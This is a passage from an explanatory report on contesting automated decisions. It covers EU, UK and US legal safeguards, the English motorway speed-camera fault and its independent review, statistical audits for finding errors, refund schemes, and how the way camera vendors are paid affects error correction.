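This would cost money, since the authority would have to train and test many models. Freiesleben and colleagues also accept that giving people their full data and letting them query the model could expose business secrets. But they argue that the right to contest means little without such information, and that an organisation unable to support that right should perhaps not automate the decision.

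This remedy works well for a misread plate, because an owner who can see the data held about them will spot the mistake. It works poorly for a case like the Pueblo roadworks, where the out-of-date record described the highway and a driver who received all their own data would still have found nothing wrong.

### What a counterfactual can reveal

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed the result, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. These explanations are easy to produce and understand, and organisations can give them without revealing how the model works. Huang and Grote ask whether they also help people contest decisions. They define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and the information only has to be strong enough to trigger a review.

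In one of Huang and Grote's cases, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. The ratio on file is wrong, perhaps because the bank's records are out of date. If the bank tells her it would have approved her with a ratio below some figure, she can calculate her real ratio, see that it is already lower and demand a correction. But many such counterfactuals are true of the same refusal. The bank might instead tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which would not help her find the error. Huang and Grote conclude that it would be easier and more reliable to show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct.

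The choice of counterfactual matters more because the organisation and the person it sanctions have opposing interests. An organisation that wants to avoid challenges can pick a true explanation that gives the person nothing to object to. Huang and Grote would therefore let people query the model themselves. They would limit the number of queries, since unlimited access could let someone copy the model or infer private data. They would also provide case workers, because a layperson may not know what to ask.

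Applied to cameras, counterfactuals turn out to be useful for some faults and useless for others:

| Fault | What a counterfactual would tell the owner | What would overturn the fine |
|---|---|---|
| False speed reading | No fine below the threshold speed | The distance the car moved between two timed photographs |
| Wrong limit in the software | No fine below a surprisingly low speed | The order that set the limit, with its start date |
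| Misread plate | How someone else should have driven | The photograph of the plate |
| Wallet mistaken for a phone | No fine with an empty hand | The wallet, or a clearer picture |
| Out-of-date zone file | No fine below the threshold speed | The zone file itself |

If the camera was set to the wrong speed limit, a driver who learns that it would have fined anyone above 65, and who remembers a sign showing 75, can spot the error. Like Aisha's ratio, this explanation works because it reveals a figure the authority relied on. Printing the limit on the notice would give that figure to every driver, whether or not they thought to ask.

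### The right to contest in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known legal right to contest an automated decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

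That list of safeguards does not apply directly when a law authorises the decision; instead, that law must contain its own "suitable measures". A bank's customer can therefore rely on the article for a right to contest, but someone whose benefits a government computer has stopped must rely on the national statute. The GDPR's preamble mentions challenging the decision as a suitable safeguard, but a preamble is not binding as an article is.

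Police forces that process data to prosecute offences come under a separate EU directive. It allows solely automated decisions with adverse effects only where a law authorises them, and human intervention is the only safeguard it names. This matters little for a speeding fine, because a driver can usually contest the offence in court under ordinary law.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted Article 22 broadly. In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, a German credit agency had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the refusal, because the agency only supplied the score and the lender did not know how it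 was calculated.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after the agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit automatically. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

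The court also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Both groups of philosophers consider this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, weak grounds for contesting a decision. If a company provided only the counterfactual, a customer like Aisha might not be able to find the mistake in her record. The requirement to show which data the company used, and how, helps her more.

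The text of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package to simplify digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the amendment would abandon the current prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early draft in which the member states' governments appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until they finish, the existing article applies.

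### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, gives a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 86 applies when someone bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system on the Act's list, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the request goes to the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it.

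The list includes systems that decide on public benefits, score people's credit or help end someone's employment, but not the closing of a customer's account as such. Its law enforcement entries cover tasks such as assessing the reliability of evidence, so it is unclear whether they extend to cameras that detect phones. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but no right to have the decision reconsidered.

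It is also unclear when the right starts to have any effect. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a law adopted that summer postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays three sections of the Act's third chapter, until 2 December 2027 for listed systems such as those used in benefits and employment.

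Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed until December 2027. An organisation could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so nobody can request an explanation. Someone seeking one could reply that the legislators postponed specific sections but not Article 86. Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to choose between them.

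Two other provisions weaken the right in the meantime. The duty to tell people that a listed system is involved in a decision about them has also been postponed, so they may not know there is anything to ask about. The Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

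### Britain's change from prohibition to permission

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations may make significant decisions solely by automated means in most circumstances, where previously they needed one of the three exceptions. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

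In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards now apply even where a statute authorises the decision, so they are clearer on this point than the EU's. Similar provisions cover the police.

The change makes people's willingness to object much more important, because a right to contest, unlike a prohibition, protects only the people who use it. If people contest automated decisions about credit or benefits as rarely as London drivers appeal against fines, the new safeguards will correct few of the mistakes that the old rule would have prevented. Supporters of the change can answer that the old rule also blocked automated decisions that were more accurate than a hurried official's, and that many organisations avoided the rule by adding a token human step.

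### A $40 fine and a lost livelihood under the American test

American federal law gives people no general right to contest an automated decision. But the Constitution bars the government from taking a person's property or liberty without due process, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The leading case on how much process is due is *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after concluding from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. They offered him a hearing afterwards, but he argued that it should have come first.

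The court weighed three things: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly take it away, and how much extra safeguards would likely help; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against Eldridge because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, and he could recover the missed payments if he won later. The dissenting judges pointed out that he had meanwhile lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession.

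The judges also had to interpret reversal rates. Eldridge cited a rate of 58.6 percent for officials' decisions that were appealed, while the government cited an overall rate of 3.3 percent. The court said that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness. It was right to be wary of both figures, since neither includes mistakes that nobody appealed.

Courts do not reduce the test to arithmetic, but a formula helps to show how it works. If an extra safeguard lowers the chance of a wrong sanction from *p* to *q*, the wrong sanction costs the person *L*, and the safeguard costs the government *B* per case, it is worth having when

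(*p* − *q*)*L* > *B*.

A hearing before every $40 camera fine would fail this test. If each hearing took $50 of staff time, it would cost more than it saved even if every fine were wrong. Holding hearings afterwards, only for people who ask, costs much less because few ask. The Supreme Court took a similar view of small sums in *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), when it accepted a 27-day wait for a hearing for a man who had paid $134.50 to recover his towed car.

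Cheaper safeguards are a closer call. Suppose checking the speed from the photographs costs $2 a ticket and catches every false reading. If a quarter of 1 percent of tickets were wrong, as Baltimore claimed, the check would save drivers an average of 10 cents a ticket, and the city could reasonably skip it. If 10 percent were wrong, as the city's secret audit found, it would save $4, twice its cost. The strength of a driver's constitutional argument therefore depends on an error rate that perhaps only the city knows.

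Suppose a city's software suspends a taxi driver's licence. The driver earns $1,000 a week and waits six weeks for a hearing, so a wrong suspension costs the driver $6,000. A $300 hearing beforehand would be worth holding if it prevented a wrong suspension in more than 5 percent of cases. A $30 letter setting out the evidence and inviting a reply would be worth sending if it did so in more than 0.5 percent. So even if the software is fairly accurate, the city should give the driver notice and a chance to answer before the suspension starts.

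The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether a state must hold a hearing before taking away a driving licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), decided before Eldridge, it held that Georgia must give a hearing to a clergyman before suspending his licence, which he needed to reach three rural communities. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), it applied the Eldridge test and let Illinois revoke a truck driver's licence without a prior hearing. The revocation followed almost automatically from earlier traffic convictions, each of which he had been able to contest in court.

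The reasoning in *Dixon* gives some support to automated sanctions when a computer only adds up proven offences, because that leaves little to dispute at a hearing. It applies less well to a model that infers fraud from patterns in someone's records, because nobody has yet had a chance to challenge the inference. Even for a simple count, the argument is weaker where people tend to pay earlier fines without contesting them.

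The test also applies only to government. A taxi driver can rely on due process if a city suspends their licence, but a ride-hailing driver generally cannot if a private company closes their account, even though they may lose just as much income. The New York driver whom Hertz billed for a camera fine faced this limit.

### When a human signature takes a decision out of the rules

In Europe a private company does have to answer for automated decisions, but a human step can release it from much of that obligation:

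| Rule | What brings a decision within it | What the person gets | Effect of a human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Human intervention and a right to contest, or whatever safeguards the authorising law provides | Falls outside if the human involvement is real |
| UK rules since 2026 | No meaningful human involvement, with significant effects | Information, human intervention and a right to contest | Falls outside if the involvement is meaningful |
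| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a listed high-risk system's output | An explanation | Still covered |
| US due process | Government takes property or liberty | Notice and some kind of hearing | Makes no difference |

According to a Mondaq commentary on the SCHUFA ruling, a bank employee's involvement must rest on real reflection, and a "pretended" review leaves the decision under Article 22. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court concluded that their role was little more than symbolic.

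It is hard for a sanctioned person to prove whether a human review was real, because the organisation holds the evidence, including how long the reviewer spent, what material they saw and how often they disagreed with the machine. The person usually sees only a letter with a name on it. If Article 22 had applied to Baltimore's speeding tickets, the city would have pointed to the police officer's signature on each one as proof of review. Regulators could require organisations to publish how long their reviewers spend on each case and what share of cases they reject.

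Even if a test could identify every sham review, people would still lose the special right to contest when a human really made the decision, although careful reviewers also make mistakes. An official could study a Pueblo photograph for ten minutes and still approve a void ticket. A customer whose bank employs a conscientious reviewer could therefore have fewer rights against a mistaken refusal than one whose bank leaves the decision to software.

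New York's camera law avoids this, because an owner can have a hearing on request however carefully the technician looked at the file.

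## How does one wrong fine lead to the correction of thousands?

A hearing usually settles one fine. To correct other people's fines, someone has to suspect that the same thing happened to them, find the cause, and search old records for those affected. This happened slowly with England's motorway cameras. A driver challenged a speeding charge on the M5, and by December 2025 the police were cancelling tens of thousands of cases.

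### A sign and a camera out of step

Electronic signs on England's busiest motorways lower the speed limit when traffic builds up and raise it again afterwards. The cameras have to apply the limit showing at that moment. National Highways, a government-owned company, began upgrading its cameras in 2019, and the upgraded cameras sometimes lagged behind the signs.

The cameras applied a new speed limit around ten seconds after the sign changed, according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*. Suppose a sign changes from 40 to 60 miles per hour, and a driver who sees it speeds up to 58. The camera still applies the old limit and records the driver as 18 miles per hour over. A car at 58 miles per hour covers about 260 metres in ten seconds, so the driver could have read the new limit well before reaching the camera.

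The fault could also catch drivers when the limit fell. Lightwood, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, told MPs that some drivers had not had enough time to respond to a change in the limit. The law firm Irwin Mitchell, in *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, links the fault to a ten-second grace period that should stop cameras from activating just after a limit changes. A driver slowing by two miles per hour each second needs the full ten seconds to go from 60 to 40, so a camera that cut the period short would catch drivers who were already slowing down.

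The police examined the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute. The speed, the car and the number plate were correct, but the speed limit was wrong, and it came from the same system. To spot the mistake, an officer would have had to compare the time of the photograph with the sign's own record of when the limit changed.

National Highways found about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, among more than six million on the affected roads. That is fewer than two a day. Across 154 cameras, it averages about 17 each, or roughly one every three months. The cameras were in 22 police areas, so an average force would have received about two wrong activations a month, and not all of them led to a penalty.

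### From the first report to the public announcement

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2019 | National Highways begins upgrading the cameras |
| January 2025 | National Highways first learns of a problem |
| 10 September 2025 | It tells the transport department about a fault on the M5, after a driver's challenge |
| 13 October 2025 | It tells ministers that the fault is national |
| 17 October 2025 | It tells the camera supplier to stop sending variable-limit data to the police |
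| 15 December 2025 | It tells the public |
| 17 November 2026 | The government publishes an independent review |

When Lightwood explained the fault to MPs in December 2025, he began with the September report to his department. The review later established that National Highways had known of a problem since January, which he had not mentioned. At the average rate, the cameras would have produced about 400 more wrong activations between January and the pause in October.

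Ministers also gave conflicting accounts of when they knew. Lightwood said he had acted as soon as he heard of the issue on 13 October, but according to his own statement, ministers first knew of the M5 fault in September. Two months later, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Motorways* (2026), he confirmed that the Transport Secretary had been briefed in September. Yet Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that when a peer said in January that the department had learned of the fault in September, the transport minister Lord Hendy replied that he thought it was October.

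The public learned of the fault 59 days after National Highways stopped the data. Lightwood said that an earlier announcement could have undermined confidence in the cameras and changed how people drove before a solution was ready. This concern had some basis, because the cameras deter speeding only if drivers believe they work. But for those two months, drivers who already had points on their licences because of the fault did not know they had grounds to challenge them.

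National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) described the people affected as "a very small number" and gave the six million activations for context. Fewer than 0.1 percent of activations were wrong, but most of the six million took place when the limit was not changing, so the fault could not have affected them. The share of wrong activations among those recorded within a few seconds of a change would have shown how badly the system worked.

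### Why the police cancelled far more cases than were wrong

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates Britain's police forces, told the forces involved to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected those cases. As a result, Lightwood said, the police were cancelling tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, which some drivers can take instead of receiving a fine and points, and dropping thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions.

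Nearly all of these drivers had probably been speeding. About one activation in 2,300 was wrong. If the police cancelled 30,000 cases and the same error rate applied to them, about 13 were wrong.

Lightwood did not explain the council's decision in detail, but English criminal procedure suggests why the council did not sort the cases. The prosecution must prove speeding beyond reasonable doubt. Courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Here, the company that ran the cameras had found such evidence itself. Any driver caught by one of the 154 cameras could have asked the police to prove that the limit was right at the time.

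The police also had limited time to prosecute. The Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988 generally requires them to send a warning of prosecution within 14 days of a speeding offence, and the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 gives them six months to start most minor cases. By December, National Highways had a way to filter out wrong activations, but the police still had to put it into use, and many cases would have expired before then.

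The police could therefore prosecute using evidence that they could not yet vouch for, or let many speeding drivers go. They dropped the cases, which seems right for a criminal penalty. But the decision favored drivers who delayed over those who cooperated. Suppose a camera correctly caught two drivers on the same afternoon. One accepted the penalty and paid at once, while the other's case was still open in October. The police dropped the second case, but the first driver was due a refund only if the records showed that the camera had been wrong.

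### What Tracey Westall found

The government appointed Tracey Westall to review what had gone wrong. She identified ten missed opportunities to deal with the fault between the first report and the public announcement, according to Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*. Ames, a transport journalist and a persistent critic of National Highways, quotes the eight failings on which Westall based her recommendations. They were:

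- limited use of data and evidence, which delayed the response
- wrong assumptions about the cause and scale of the fault
- a failure to listen to some people's concerns
- a lack of pace and ownership
- a failure to follow the company's own processes, including those for a crisis
- leadership and governance that were not visible enough
- poor communication with other organisations
- limited strategic understanding of the technology.

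Westall concluded that senior leaders "did not grasp ownership of the issue as swiftly and decisively" as they should have. The wrong assumptions about scale probably mattered most for the drivers. A company that believes a fault is local will check one stretch of the M5, and drivers wrongly fined elsewhere will hear nothing. National Highways took about a month after alerting the department to establish that the fault was national, although it had already had eight months since the first report and held the records it needed.

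All ten missed opportunities fall within eleven months, but the cameras had been producing wrong activations since at least 2021. Before those eleven months, nobody at National Highways knew there was anything to investigate, so faster escalation would have shortened only the last stage of the failure, not the first four years.

The review also had limits from the start, as its terms in the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) show. Westall was a non-executive director of the department, which sponsors National Highways, so she was independent of the company but less so of the ministers whose response was also in question. Her remit covered the company's handling of the fault and its dealings with suppliers. It excluded blame and legal liability, and did not extend to the Home Office, which had approved the cameras,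 or the police, who had used the evidence.

Ministers had received the report in July 2026, according to a *Daily Mail* account that Ames quotes, and published it in November on the day of a major report about youth unemployment. The newspaper reported accusations that the government was trying to bury the camera report. Whatever the reason for the delay, other organisations with similar cameras had to wait four more months to read about the mistakes.

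### The second possible fault

National Highways said in a December 2025 press release that a fix was "being rolled out". *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that ten months later the minister Justin Madders could not tell MPs when it would be in place. Madders pointed out that the fault affected cameras on 440 miles of road, about 0.2 percent of England's network. Ames objected that motorways are a small part of any road network but depend heavily on drivers obeying the signs.

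In November 2026 Madders announced that testing had found another possible problem with how the cameras activated in certain circumstances. This problem also came from the 2019 upgrade. The Home Office then withdrew the cameras' type approval, so the police could no longer use them for enforcement.

National Highways had bought the system on condition that the system's approval continued. It therefore ended its arrangement with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement, and began considering further commercial and legal options. Ames notes that the cameras can also catch drivers who enter a lane closed by an overhead red X. Motorists stranded in such lanes depend on others obeying the sign, so withdrawing the cameras also reduces safety.

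The second problem also shows a weakness in searching old cases for a known defect. National Highways looked for camera activations that came too soon after a speed limit changed. That search could find everyone affected by the delay, but it would miss a driver wrongly caught for another reason. After finding one fault in an upgrade, an authority should also test a random sample of the cases its search has cleared.

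Type approval had not protected drivers from the original fault either, because the fault arose from the interaction of two systems, as Lord Hendy told the Lords. On a road with variable speed limits, somebody has to test the camera and the signs together, and test them again after an update to either. When a peer asked what the government was doing to audit other traffic cameras, Hendy said there was an audit process but he could not describe it in detail.

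### What a random audit can find

Suppose a city issues 1,000 fines, 100 of them wrong, and 1 percent of drivers contest. If wrongly fined drivers are no more likely to contest than the others, the city receives ten appeals, one of them from a wrongly fined driver. The hearing officer cancels that fine. The cancellation looks the same as one granted because the owner had sold the car, so nobody learns about the other 99 wrong fines.

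If each of the 100 wrongly fined drivers has a 1 percent chance of contesting the fine, there is about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that none of them will.

Suppose an auditor draws 100 of the 1,000 fines at random and checks each one properly. The chance of picking only correct fines is about 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times, or roughly 1 in 38,000. It is slightly lower because the auditor does not draw the same fine twice. On average, the auditor finds ten wrong fines, enough to show what they have in common.

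In general, if a share *w* of a large number of fines is wrong, an audit of *n* fines finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*.

The audit works much less well when mistakes are rare:

| Share of cases that are wrong | Chance that an audit of 100 finds one | Cases needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | over 99.99 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 63 percent | 299 |
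| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.044 percent (English cameras) | 4 percent | about 6,800 |

A random audit of 100 activations would almost certainly have missed the English fault. An audit of 6,800 would probably have found it, but checking that many cases to find one example takes a lot of work.

The auditor could do better by sampling where a fault is most likely. In England, only activations near a change of limit could have been wrong. If these made up 2 percent of the total, about 2.2 percent of them would have been wrong, and an auditor who checked about 135 of them would have had a 95 percent chance of finding an error. Someone has to think of the danger in advance, but an engineer connecting a camera to a changing sign might reasonably ask what happens when the two disagree. A sensible programme would also take a random sample to look for faults that nobody has thought of.

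The auditors also need evidence from outside the camera, which in England was the sign's log. Somebody then has to act on what they find, which did not happen with Baltimore's undisclosed audit.

### What complaints reveal when someone counts them

An authority can also learn more from the appeals it already receives if it counts them by camera, date and reason.

Suppose that a camera normally has two cancelled fines a month, and one month it has nine. If cancellations happen independently at a steady rate, the number in a month follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur by chance. With an average *λ*, the probability of exactly *k* cancellations is

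*e*^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!.

With an average of two cancellations, the probability of nine or more is about 0.00024, or 1 in 4,200. Bad luck is a poor explanation, so the authority should send someone to look at the camera. A hearing officer deciding one case at a time could see the same nine cancellations as unrelated mistakes.

An authority with many cameras will still get false alarms. If New York's roughly 2,200 cameras each averaged two cancellations a month, one of them would reach nine or more by chance about every two months. Inspecting one sound camera every two months is little work. But cancellations are not always independent. A newspaper story about a badly placed sign might send twenty drivers to hearings in the same week. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect the camera, and the inspector has to establish whether anything is wrong.

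Pooling detects fewer faults when few drivers contest their fines. For cancellations to rise from two to nine, seven more wrongly fined drivers must contest and win. If 3 percent of wrongly fined drivers contest, which is the overall rate in New York, the camera must issue about 233 extra wrong fines that month to trigger the alarm. If 1 percent contest, it must issue about 700. Pooling can catch a camera that suddenly goes badly wrong, but a smaller fault may never trigger the alarm.

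This alarm would have missed the English fault because each camera produced only about one wrong activation every three months. Even if every affected driver had complained, no single camera would have stood out, although 2,650 complaints in total would have been hard to ignore.

Counting challenges by the reason drivers gave would have worked better. If all 2,650 activations had led to penalties and 1 percent of the drivers had contested them, there would have been about 26 challenges, or five or six a year across the country. Each of the 22 police forces would have seen about one in the whole period, and its staff could easily have assumed the driver had misremembered the sign. A single office that received all 26 would have seen unconnected drivers in different counties all saying that the sign had shown a higher limit.

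Such an office would need staff to record why each driver complained and what the authority decided, including when the authority backs down. It would also need the power to demand the camera and sign records. In England, drivers raised their objections with the police or the courts, while National Highways held the data that could have shown they were right. The challenge on the M5 led to a wider correction only because it reached National Highways and somebody there looked beyond that case.

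### Refunds that arrive and refunds people must claim

Once National Highways knew the cause, it could search its records for others affected without waiting for them to complain. It gave the police data identifying wrong activations since 2021, and Lightwood told it to extend the search back to 2019, when the upgrade began. In a January answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Speed Limits* (2026), he said the extended search was under way.

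The police were to contact the drivers, starting with the most serious cases. The drivers would get their money back and have any wrongly issued points removed. The official guidance *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* told people who thought they were affected to wait for the police to write to them.

Telling drivers to wait for a letter spares them the effort that deters people from appealing, and the letters reach drivers who never suspected a mistake. A driver who had paid three years earlier and forgotten about it could still get a refund. But if the search misses someone, that person waits for a letter that does not come and cannot tell whether the police are slow or have decided the fine was correct. A better notice would give a date by which everyone affected should have heard, and a way to ask for a check after that.

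Some losses do not appear in the authority's records, so automatic refunds cannot cover them. In the Lords, Lord Young of Cookham asked about drivers who had taken time off work for a speed awareness course, or had lost their licences and then their jobs. Lord Hendy replied that the police would tell people how to contact National Highways if they had evidence of such costs. Lord Burnett of Maldon pointed out that insurers may not explain how much of a higher premium is due to penalty points. Lord Hendy thought a driver should be able to use the increase in premium from one year to the next as evidence, if nothing but the points had changed.

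Drivers received the smaller part of their loss automatically but had to prove the larger part. A wrongly fined motorist may get £100 back without asking, while one who lost a job has to gather payslips, letters and a convincing account of why the employer dismissed them.

Chicago instead dealt with a fault in its procedures by settling a class action, a lawsuit brought on behalf of many people at once. It agreed to the $38.75 million settlement in 2017. Drivers had argued that the city did not send a second notice that its own rules required before it held them liable for camera tickets, and that it added late penalties too soon. About 1.2 million people were eligible. The city set aside $26.75 million to refund half of what people had paid, and agreed to forgive $12 million in unpaid debts. Drivers had to file a claim by a deadline to get a refund.

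| | English motorways | Chicago settlement |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Cameras applied the wrong limit | The city skipped a required notice |
| Who started each refund | The authorities, using their records | The driver, by filing a claim |
| Share of the fine returned | All of it | Half |
| Who could miss out | Drivers whom the search overlooked | Drivers who did not claim in time |

Refund schemes like Chicago's seem to depend on many people not claiming. The city's $26.75 million fund could cover 535,000 refunds of $50 on $100 tickets, fewer than half the number of people eligible. Some of those people owed the city money and had nothing to reclaim, and some tickets were for smaller amounts. Even so, if most people who had paid had claimed half their money back, the fund could have run short and the refunds would have had to shrink.

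Chicago's half refund was a reasonable compromise. The city held drivers liable without giving them a fair chance to respond, but many had probably run a red light, and nobody can say what they would have proved. Both sides also had to weigh the risk of losing the lawsuit, and negotiations might never have produced a full automatic refund. Some of the tickets were years old, so the city may not have known where all the drivers lived.

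Even so, the city had records of the tickets and payments, and its own staff had caused the problem. Asking drivers to claim refunds put the work on the people it owed, and the obstacles that stop people from appealing also stop them from claiming. Suppose an authority owes $100 to each of 10,000 drivers. It returns $950,000 if automatic refunds reach 95 percent of them, but only $100,000 if it waits for claims and 10 percent file one.

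Automatic refunds can also go to the wrong party when the person who paid the authority did not bear the cost. If the city had refunded the camera fine that Hertz paid for its New York customer, the money would have gone to Hertz. Payment records do not show who bore the loss, so the authority would have to tell the company to pass the refund on and tell the driver to expect it.

Either kind of look-back needs surviving records. Because New York destroys old camera images, it would probably have to trace a four-year fault through logs and payment records. Logs might reveal a wrong speed limit, but not that software had mistaken a wallet for a phone. Deleting most images makes sense because it protects drivers' privacy, but an authority could keep a small random sample for longer, with faces and plates obscured, for auditors to check when a fault is discovered.

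## What do vendor contracts and fine revenue do to error correction?

An authority that finds a fault in its cameras usually has to give money back. The vendor, which often holds the records that would reveal the fault, may also lose money, depending on how it is paid. Critics of cameras say that vendors paid per ticket have little reason to look for mistakes. This is a strong argument against some contracts, including Baltimore's, but Chicago paid its vendors flat fees and still issued tens of thousands of disputed tickets.

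### Four ways to pay a vendor

*Caution* (Madsen and Baxandall, 2011), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG, compared contracts when nearly 700 American local governments had hired camera companies. Some contracts paid the vendor a share of each fine. Suffolk County, New York, gave its vendor half. Baton Rouge kept 65 percent of a fine if the driver paid after the first notice but 55 percent if it took a second, so the vendor earned more from drivers who paid late.

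Other cities paid a flat monthly fee. Sacramento paid Redflex between $3,750 and $5,050 a month for each approach to a junction, regardless of how many tickets resulted. Redflex could therefore earn more by adding cameras but not by issuing more tickets.

Under a "cost-neutral" contract, the city owes a monthly fee but can delay paying it if the fines do not cover it. Tallahassee's contract put all fine revenue towards the vendor's invoices first and cancelled any debt still unpaid when the contract ended. Suppose the fee is $4,000 a month and the city receives $100 from each fine. The first 40 fines each month are worth $100 each to the vendor, and any more are worth nothing to it. If drivers slow down and the camera produces fewer than 40 fines a month, the vendor needs the money from every fine, at a time when a larger share of fines tends to be wrong.

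| Contract | What the vendor gains from one more paid fine | What it has reason to want |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per ticket | The fee | More tickets |
| Share of revenue | A percentage of the fine | More paid fines |
| Cost-neutral | The city's whole share until the monthly fee is covered, then nothing | Enough fines to cover the fee |
| Flat fee | Nothing | More cameras and a renewed contract |

A vendor contract can combine a flat fee with payment by ticket volume. Washington, D.C., replaced revenue sharing with a flat fee in 2002, after critics complained that profit was driving the programme. In 2005 it added a payment of about $20,000 for every 2,500 tickets above 53,750 a month, or about $8 a ticket.

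The vendor's pay can also affect where the cameras go. Roseville, California, proposed a set of intersections to Redflex under a cost-neutral contract. Redflex replied that none would pay for itself unless the city also fined drivers for rolling right turns on red. The city refused, and the contract ended before anyone installed a camera.

The Federal Highway Administration advised against paying vendors by the ticket, and Maryland now bans it, but some vendors there may still earn a share of fine revenue. According to the Maryland Police Training and Standards Commission's *Speed Monitoring Systems Annual Report FY 2025* (2025), the vendors in Brentwood, Capitol Heights, Colmar Manor and Smithsburg each received between 38.3 and 38.5 percent of the town's fine revenue, although one of these towns took in more than four times as much as another. Flat fees would be unlikely to produce such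 similar percentages, but the commission does not publish the contracts and there could be another explanation.

Hyattsville shows the opposite risk, in which the town has a reason to want more tickets and the vendor does not. The town took in $84,690 and paid its vendor $140,500, apparently a flat fee. At $40 a fine, it would have needed about 3,500 paid fines to cover the vendor's bill, but it issued only 2,134.

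### When a doubtful ticket pays

Suppose a vendor earns *r* for each ticket and one of its reviewers is unsure about a case. Let *e* be the chance that the ticket is wrong, *q* the chance that someone finds the mistake, and *d* the charge that the vendor then has to pay. On money alone, the vendor does better to issue the ticket if

*r* > *e* × *q* × *d*.

If a vendor earns $20 a ticket and someone finds 1 error in 100, the charge for each error found must exceed $4,000 to deter the vendor from issuing a ticket that is as likely to be wrong as right. That is 100 times a $40 fine, and no vendor would sign such a contract. If someone finds half of the errors, a charge of just over $80 is enough.

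In Chicago, drivers contested 4.6 percent of the red-light tickets issued from 2007 to 2013. If wrongly ticketed drivers contested at that rate and always won, the charge would have to exceed about $870. If the city also audited one ticket in ten at random and the auditors recognised every mistake, the chance of finding an error would rise to about 14 percent, and the charge would only have to exceed about $280.

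A vendor paid per ticket also has a reason to be slow to switch off a faulty camera. Baltimore's five faulty cameras issued at least 15,000 tickets, which at $20 each would have been worth at least $300,000 to the vendor.

A vendor can also lose its contract, as the supplier of England's motorway cameras lost its enforcement work. Losing a contract can matter far more than any charge. Baltimore paid its current vendor about $10.5 million in the year to June 2025. If each error that came to light raised the chance of losing a year of that income by 1 in 10,000, each would cost the vendor about $1,050 on average. But this risk deters a vendor only if officials act on errors and other cities hear about them. Baltimore, for example, kept its audit of Xerox's cameras secret, and Chicago hired Xerox.

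### Baltimore's bounty system

In December 2014 Baltimore's inspector general reported that the city had paid two vendors, Xerox and Brekford, for each citation. According to *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight*, the office called this a "bounty system" that encouraged vendors to put the number of tickets ahead of their quality.

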